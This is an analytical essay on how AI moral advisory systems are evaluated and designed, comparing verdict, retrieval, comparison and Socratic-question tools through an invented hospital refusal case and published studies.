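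The method also compares a model's public justification with its underlying reasoning to find out whether the justification only makes the answer sound good, since a good debater can withstand hostile questions about a bad position. A simpler check is to change only the fact that a program cites as decisive. If the stated reason for accepting a patient's refusal is that she is competent, the program's advice should usually change when she is no longer competent.

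### Whose judgement is the standard?

The majority agreement that Anderson and Anderson report among their five ethicists is weak evidence of agreement in the wider profession. The project's own ethicist always agreed with the program, so it needed support from only two of the other four. If ethicists in general are evenly split on a question and the four answer independently, the probability that at least two of them agree with the program is 11/16, or 69%. Most of this panel could therefore often agree with a verdict that half the profession rejects.

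A small panel can also share assumptions that a larger one would question. The NSPE's board consists of seven licensed engineers, and MedEthEx's standard came largely from one book and one ethicist. McLaren and Ashley have a reasonable defence for relying on the board, because an engineer answers to her profession and needs to know how its board thinks, whether or not she agrees. Meier and colleagues drew METHAD's cases from several collections and claimed only to reproduce what committees typically recommend. The Andersons wanted a consensus of ethicists so that a principle would not depend on one person's opinion, but their test fell short of that.

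Asking the public instead creates other problems. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) audited Delphi, a language model trained on large collections of people's moral judgements, which could judge almost any situation a user described. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, the paper questions whether any set of situations is representative enough to learn from, and whether a record of what people think can become a guide to what they should do. It also warns that automating moral judgements inhibits debate about them.

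A bigger panel doesn't guarantee a coherent standard either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a review for the 2026 conference of the AAAI, point out that a group's combined judgements can be inconsistent. An invented panel of three ethicists shows how. They are considering a patient who has refused treatment, and all three think her refusal should stand only if she is competent and competent refusals must always stand:

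| | Is she competent? | Must a competent refusal always stand? | Should her refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ethicist's views are consistent, but the majority's verdict conflicts with the majority's reasons. A program trained on the verdict would learn to override the refusal, while one trained on the reasons would learn to accept it. Someone has to choose between these methods, because counting more votes can't determine which to use.

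### The same habits with language models

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They found the following practices:

| What the evaluation did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Scored verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
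| Graded the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Used some form of moral Turing test | 7 |
| Tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information | 3 |
| Gave the model unfiltered information | 1 |
| Checked whether the stated reasons had really produced the verdict | 0 |

Nearly all the papers used what the review calls prepackaged cases, in which the experimenter has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues say, rhetorically, that this does 99% of the work for the model and tests it on the last 1%. MedEthEx's users did much the same for that system when they entered a patient's autonomy as a single digit. The only clear exception in the review had models play text-based games, where they had to find the relevant details themselves.

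The newer evaluations are better in other ways. They use far more cases (one dataset has over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem), and about two thirds of the papers address how the wording of a case affects the answer. None of the early evaluations in the table above reports asking a program's judges the same question twice, or in different words.

Newer studies have also lost some good features of the earlier work. METHAD used cases that had gone before real ethics committees, and SIROCCO used cases that a professional board had decided. Only 14 of the 69 papers used cases from real-world sources, while 37 used artificial dilemmas. With the early systems, there was also no risk that the test cases were already in the training data.

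Snoswell and colleagues argue that most complex moral questions have no single correct answer to score against. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. These standards are sensible, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, so the choice of judges matters as much as before. The review's searches ended in July 2025, so it doesn't cover newer work such as the test based on critical questions.

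### A better test

A better test of an advisory tool would start with cases new to both the builders and the program. Several hospitals, for example, could supply recent cases that their ethics committees had discussed but not published. The program should receive the staff's original notes rather than a tidy summary. The researchers should keep the disputed cases and report them separately.

The judges should come from other institutions and have no connection with the project. They should write down their own verdicts and reasons before they see the program's. Comparing their verdicts would also show how often they agree with each other. If two judges agree on only 80% of the cases, a program that agrees with one of them 78% of the time is doing about as well as could be expected. The judges would then grade the reasons for missed facts, bad arguments and failure to consider a serious alternative,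 without knowing which reasons came from the program. A program could earn a good grade for its reasons even if a judge rejects its verdict.

To find out whether the tool helps, researchers would need to randomly assign health workers to decide cases with or without it, and give both groups the same time and documents. This would take more cases than most of the early builders used. Suppose judges rate 60% of decisions as well reasoned without the tool, and the researchers want to detect an increase to 75%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), they need about 150 independent decisions in each group. If each worker decides several cases, they will need more decisions, because those made by the same person tend to be similar.

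Some of the cases should be ones where the program gives bad advice. A program that improves people's answers on average could still do harm if they follow its mistakes, and the average alone wouldn't show this. The researchers could compare how often workers made the same mistake with and without the program's advice. Robbins, Wallace and Puka's trial of their web pages and the trial of MedEthEx Online had already compared people who used a program with people who didn't, so the early builders of advisory systems had examples to follow for this comparison.

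## Should a tool give a verdict or only material for judgement?

Such a trial could also compare different kinds of tool, because the early builders disagreed about how much a program should give its user. MedEthEx recommended an action. SIROCCO supplied past cases and provisions from a code of ethics, Truth-Teller compared two dilemmas, and the teaching software asked the student a series of questions.

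### One refusal, four designs

No single case would have suited all of these programs, so the illustration below shows what each might produce if its design were rebuilt for a hospital nurse. The outputs are invented, except for MedEthEx's verdict, which follows from applying its published rule to these entries.

Mr Hall, 71, has a badly infected foot. His surgeon wants to remove two toes, and without the operation the infection will probably kill him. He understands this but refuses. He says he doesn't want to be a burden on his daughter, who sits beside the bed and answers half the questions for him. The nurse must decide whether to accept his refusal or try again to change his mind.

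| Design | What the nurse enters | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict (MedEthEx) | Severe harm, a large loss of benefit, a refusal that is not fully autonomous | Try again to change his mind. |
| Retrieval (SIROCCO) | The facts in order, in a restricted vocabulary | A provision on voluntary consent, and an old case in which a committee told staff to see a patient without her son in the room |
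| Comparison (Truth-Teller) | Mr Hall's case and a second one, about a man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds | Both men will probably die without treatment. The reason for accepting the refusal is stronger in the religious man's case, because he has held his beliefs for decades. |
| Questions (teaching software) | Her own answers | Whom will your decision affect? What don't you know yet? What else could you do? Has your first answer changed? |

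The verdict is the quickest to read, but it would reverse if the nurse entered a fully autonomous refusal.

The most useful idea in the table is to talk to Mr Hall alone. Retrieval supplies it only because a committee once thought of it. The questions might lead the nurse to it, though at the end of a shift she might leave "What else could you do?" blank. "Try again" is compatible with talking to him alone but doesn't suggest it. The comparison doesn't suggest it either, and how useful the comparison is depends on which second case she chooses.

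If a tool gives verdicts, people can count how many are wrong, an advantage that critics of verdicts tend to overlook. A list of sensible questions is almost never wrong, so it is safer to use but much harder to evaluate.

### An advisor that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) make the fullest case for verdicts in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start with two people who fall short of their own standards in small, ordinary ways, mainly because they lack time and information. A woman who cares about the environment throws her cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. A man who cares about animals chooses eggs by the picture on the box.

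The artificial moral advisor would gather the facts, apply values the user had given it and name the option that fits them best, perhaps ranking the others. It would be fast and give the same advice whenever the values and relevant facts were the same. People are less consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu point out, for example, that outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which do more damage, did not. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) also think AI could help reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and they use kidney allocation as their test case.

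A user of the artificial moral advisor wouldn't need to know any moral theory, because the program could ask what she considers appropriate in various situations and work out rules from her answers. Giubilini and Savulescu cite the 2006 article by the Andersons and Armen as a model of how this might work. But MedEthEx learned from ethicists and gave every user the same advice, whereas this advisor would learn from each user and could give two nurses opposite advice about Mr Hall. That seems fine for a choice about eggs, but much less attractive when someone else bears the consequences, which may include death. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could also take in the values of people close to the user, such as a vegetarian partner, but in a hospital the patient's values would surely have to come first.

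One objection is that the advisor would serve a cruel person as efficiently as a kind one. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that moral experts could build in filters so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal. They accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. But a filter on killing brings back the problem of open texture, because somebody would have to decide whether switching off a ventilator, which hospitals do regularly, counts as killing.

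Lara and Deckers (2019) object, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, that once the user has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the program's advice. She doesn't need to understand how her values led to that advice, so if the program stopped working, she might decide no better than before. She may also become less willing to question her values if a machine she considers reliable keeps acting on them. Savulescu had conceded in an earlier paper with Hannah Maslen that such a machine might encourage users to defer to it.

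Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that the advice will sometimes shock the user. Someone who asks the advisor to apply utilitarian principles may be told to give away half her income. She might then decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Either way, she has thought about her principles. But this works only when the advice surprises her, and an advisor built from her own values will often confirm what she already believes.

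### Finding out what the user values

The proposal also assumes that a program can identify a user's values correctly. At the University of Cape Town, Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, tested three ways of doing something similar. The work drew on Genet, a model of a system that lets users choose which moral theory an automated agent will follow. Most people don't know the philosophical vocabulary needed to choose directly, so Seakgwa built three prototypes that classified them by their answers. One used psychologists' questionnaires about moral theories, another short scenarios about values, and the third thought experiments.

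Twenty people took part in the online evaluation. All three prototypes got acceptable scores on a standard usability scale, and none was clearly easier to use than the others. They were also about equally inaccurate. Seakgwa could not predict participants' moral judgements even with questionnaires that psychologists had validated.

The study shows that people can find a tool usable even when it misclassifies them. With only 20 participants, it can't show that the task is impossible, and Seakgwa doesn't claim that it does.

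There are at least two ways to explain the inaccuracy. Perhaps most people don't have one moral theory, which Giubilini and Savulescu also believe. In that case, an advisor that learned from a user's judgements might do better than one that assigned her to a theory. Or perhaps people do have a theory but often fail to follow it, which is the failing the artificial moral advisor is meant to correct. Both explanations produce the same data, so when a user's judgement departs from her supposed theory, the program has no obvious way to determine which of the two to correct.

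### Deference, skill and responsibility

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, use an example about the weather to explain what is wrong with deference. A man can tell his friend that it is raining or point at the window. She learns the same fact either way, but if he tells her, she relies on his word instead of her own eyes. Landes and colleagues call a program an "authority machine" if its design encourages people to take its advice at face value, and an "inspiration machine" if it helps them to see the point for themselves.

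They prefer inspiration for three reasons. A person who knows that an action is wrong, but not why, will struggle with the next case and can't justify herself to others. Moral skill also needs practice, as speaking a foreign language does. People who always defer don't help their community work out what is right or notice when its authorities are mistaken.

MedEthEx looks like an authority machine by this standard, but not a pure one. Its rule is short enough for a nurse to find the clause behind the advice. Advice to try again because the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous gives her a reason to check, which a bare "try again" would not. Landes and colleagues accept that even a flat assertion can inspire someone who treats it as a claim to think about, and note that a pointed question can work as an instruction. The form of the output therefore influences how people use it but doesn't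 determine it. An engineer could, for example, copy the verdict of a case that SIROCCO retrieved as obediently as she would follow a recommendation.

The argument about skill relies partly on an analogy with satellite navigation, which makes people worse at finding their own way. The worry is reasonable for someone who consults an advisor on everything from eggs to charities, but less convincing for a nurse who meets a disputed refusal once a month and makes dozens of smaller moral decisions in between. She can probably also get practice as well as advice if she writes down her own answer before she sees the program's.

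Responsibility is harder to protect through design. If Mr Hall dies and his daughter asks why nobody pressed him further, "the program advised us to accept" would at most explain how the nurse came to act, not justify the decision.

### Trust and influence

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), Myers and Everett of the University of Kent asked whether people would trust such advisors at all. They ran four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. They gave their own view, then read an advisor's recommendation with a one-sentence justification. Some participants saw only human advisors and the others only AI advisors, but the recommendations and justifications were the same.

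Participants trusted the AI advisors less than human advisors, were less willing to rely on them for other issues and would blame a person more for following an AI's advice. A second experiment with 1,030 people, which included dilemmas about helping strangers or people close to home, gave the same results. The differences in trust were not large, with reported coefficients of 0.12 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. The researchers had planned for an effect of about 0.3. Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they were less inclined to expect that they would agree next time than when they agreed with a human advisor.

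The finding about blame suggests that a nurse who follows a program won't escape criticism by saying she relied on it, and may be criticised more than if she had followed a colleague. It doesn't show how responsible she would feel, which is probably what affects the care she takes.

Trust is a poor guide to the quality of advice, as the last experiment illustrates. An armed man will blow up a building unless an employee kills a colleague. The 377 participants compared four advisors across three versions of the story:

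- One always said that the employee should not kill.
- One always said that he should.
- One changed from "no" to "yes" when the number of people saved rose from five to about 1,000.
- One changed from "no" to "yes" when the employee was a woman instead of a man.

Participants agreed about equally with the advisor that always said no and the one whose advice depended on the numbers, but they trusted the rigid one more. A company that adjusted its advisor to increase users' trust could easily make it less responsive to facts that matter. Nearly half the participants (48.5%) picked the advisor that always said yes as most likely to be an AI.

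These experiments didn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) that did. Participants read ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human advisor. Whether they found it acceptable to sacrifice one man on a footbridge to save others depended on the advice, and the effect was the same under both labels.

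So people may say they trust a program less and still move towards its answer. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of experiments used different dilemmas and questions. But if it holds, builders can't assume that scepticism and the freedom to ignore advice will protect users from a bad verdict.

The Kent results also suggest that programs could be useful without giving a verdict. After allowing for participants' own opinions, Myers and Everett found that recommending harm for the greater good reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors. A program could therefore raise an unpopular option that a colleague might be too embarrassed to mention.

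### An assistant that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers want a program with no values of its own and none that the user has entered in advance. The user would propose an answer, the program would examine it, and the user would then decide. The program would check whether the facts support her view, whether her terms are ambiguous and whether her argument is valid. It would also tell her what the main ethical theories imply, warn her if she was too tired or hungry to think well, and help her carry out her decision. It might ask Mr Hall's nurse why she thinks the daughter is pressing him, or what he means by "burden".

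They see their assistant as a successor to Ethos and the Dax Cowart program, and contrast it with systems that build in a particular theory. They count Jeremy, W.D. and MedEthEx among those systems, which is fair. They also include Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, which is more doubtful because neither told its user what to do.

Unlike those older programs, a Socratic assistant would have to respond to the user's actual reasons. That is far easier to imagine with today's language models than it was in 2019. Nobody had yet developed the Socratic assistant commercially when Nautilus published an interview about such systems, after ChatGPT had become famous.

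The main objection, which Lara and Deckers raise themselves, is that clearer thinking may not change what people do. An engineer could conclude after a long dialogue that she ought to report a fault, then say nothing because she fears for her job. Lara and Deckers reply that good arguments can change what people care about, and that virtual reality could make the effects on distant people more vivid. They also expect a program to persuade people better than a human partner would, because it lacks human weaknesses of logic and will. The Kent findings are evidence against this last claim, but they aren't decisive, because the advisors in those experiments gave recommendations, and people might be less suspicious of a program that only asked questions.

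The assistant is also less neutral than it sounds. One of the sample questions, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", asserts that the user's claim has no such basis. More seriously, the program would push users to bring all their judgements under one ultimate criterion. In Lara and Deckers's example, someone who defends one action because it makes people happy and another because it respects a person, whatever the effect on happiness, has to find a higher principle that reconciles the two. A follower of Ross would refuse to look for one, and a casuist would see no need to. The assistant would therefore treat a way of reasoning behind several of the early systems as a mistake. Lara and Deckers could remove this function and keep the rest, but it shows how easily a list of questions can incorporate an ethical theory.

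Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic design, but they admit that careful moral thinking is draining and that people dislike having their inconsistencies pointed out. Users also have to believe that the questions are worth answering, and a nurse with four other patients waiting may reasonably decide that they are not.

### Which design for which user?

For students, questions are the best choice, because the purpose is to build skill and a verdict would give them the answer. There is little evidence for this, but the web pages that Robbins, Wallace and Puka tested did help people think of more options.

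An engineer who must answer to a professional board is better off with a tool that retrieves material than with one that gives a verdict, because she needs to know what the board has said. SIROCCO's tests suggest that a program can help her find this, but they give no evidence that she would then make better decisions.

A verdict suits the shopper buying eggs, because she mostly lacks information and a mistake would do her little harm. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal is also most persuasive in cases like hers.

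The choice is hardest for the nurse. If no ethics committee is available, a verdict gives her the most help in the least time, but without training in ethics she may not recognise a bad one. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues is a reason to have her record her own answer before she sees the program's. The program should also show which entry its advice depends on. With a rule as small as MedEthEx's, it could run the case twice, once treating the refusal as fully autonomous and once not, and withhold the verdict if the results differed. A nurse who was unsure about autonomy would get a recommendation much less often, but in Mr Hall's case she would learn that the recommendation depends on whether the refusal is really his own, which she can ask him about.

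Comparing cases has the least evidence as an aid to decisions, because Truth-Teller's graders assessed its texts but did not use them to decide anything. It might work best when two colleagues disagree and each has a different earlier case in mind.

None of these studies tested all four designs on the same cases with similar users, or followed people long enough to see whether their moral skills grew or declined. The participants in Kent had nothing at stake in the dilemmas they read. They also judged the advisors as possible users or as onlookers, so the results don't show how a patient would feel about a program helping to decide whether to accept his refusal.
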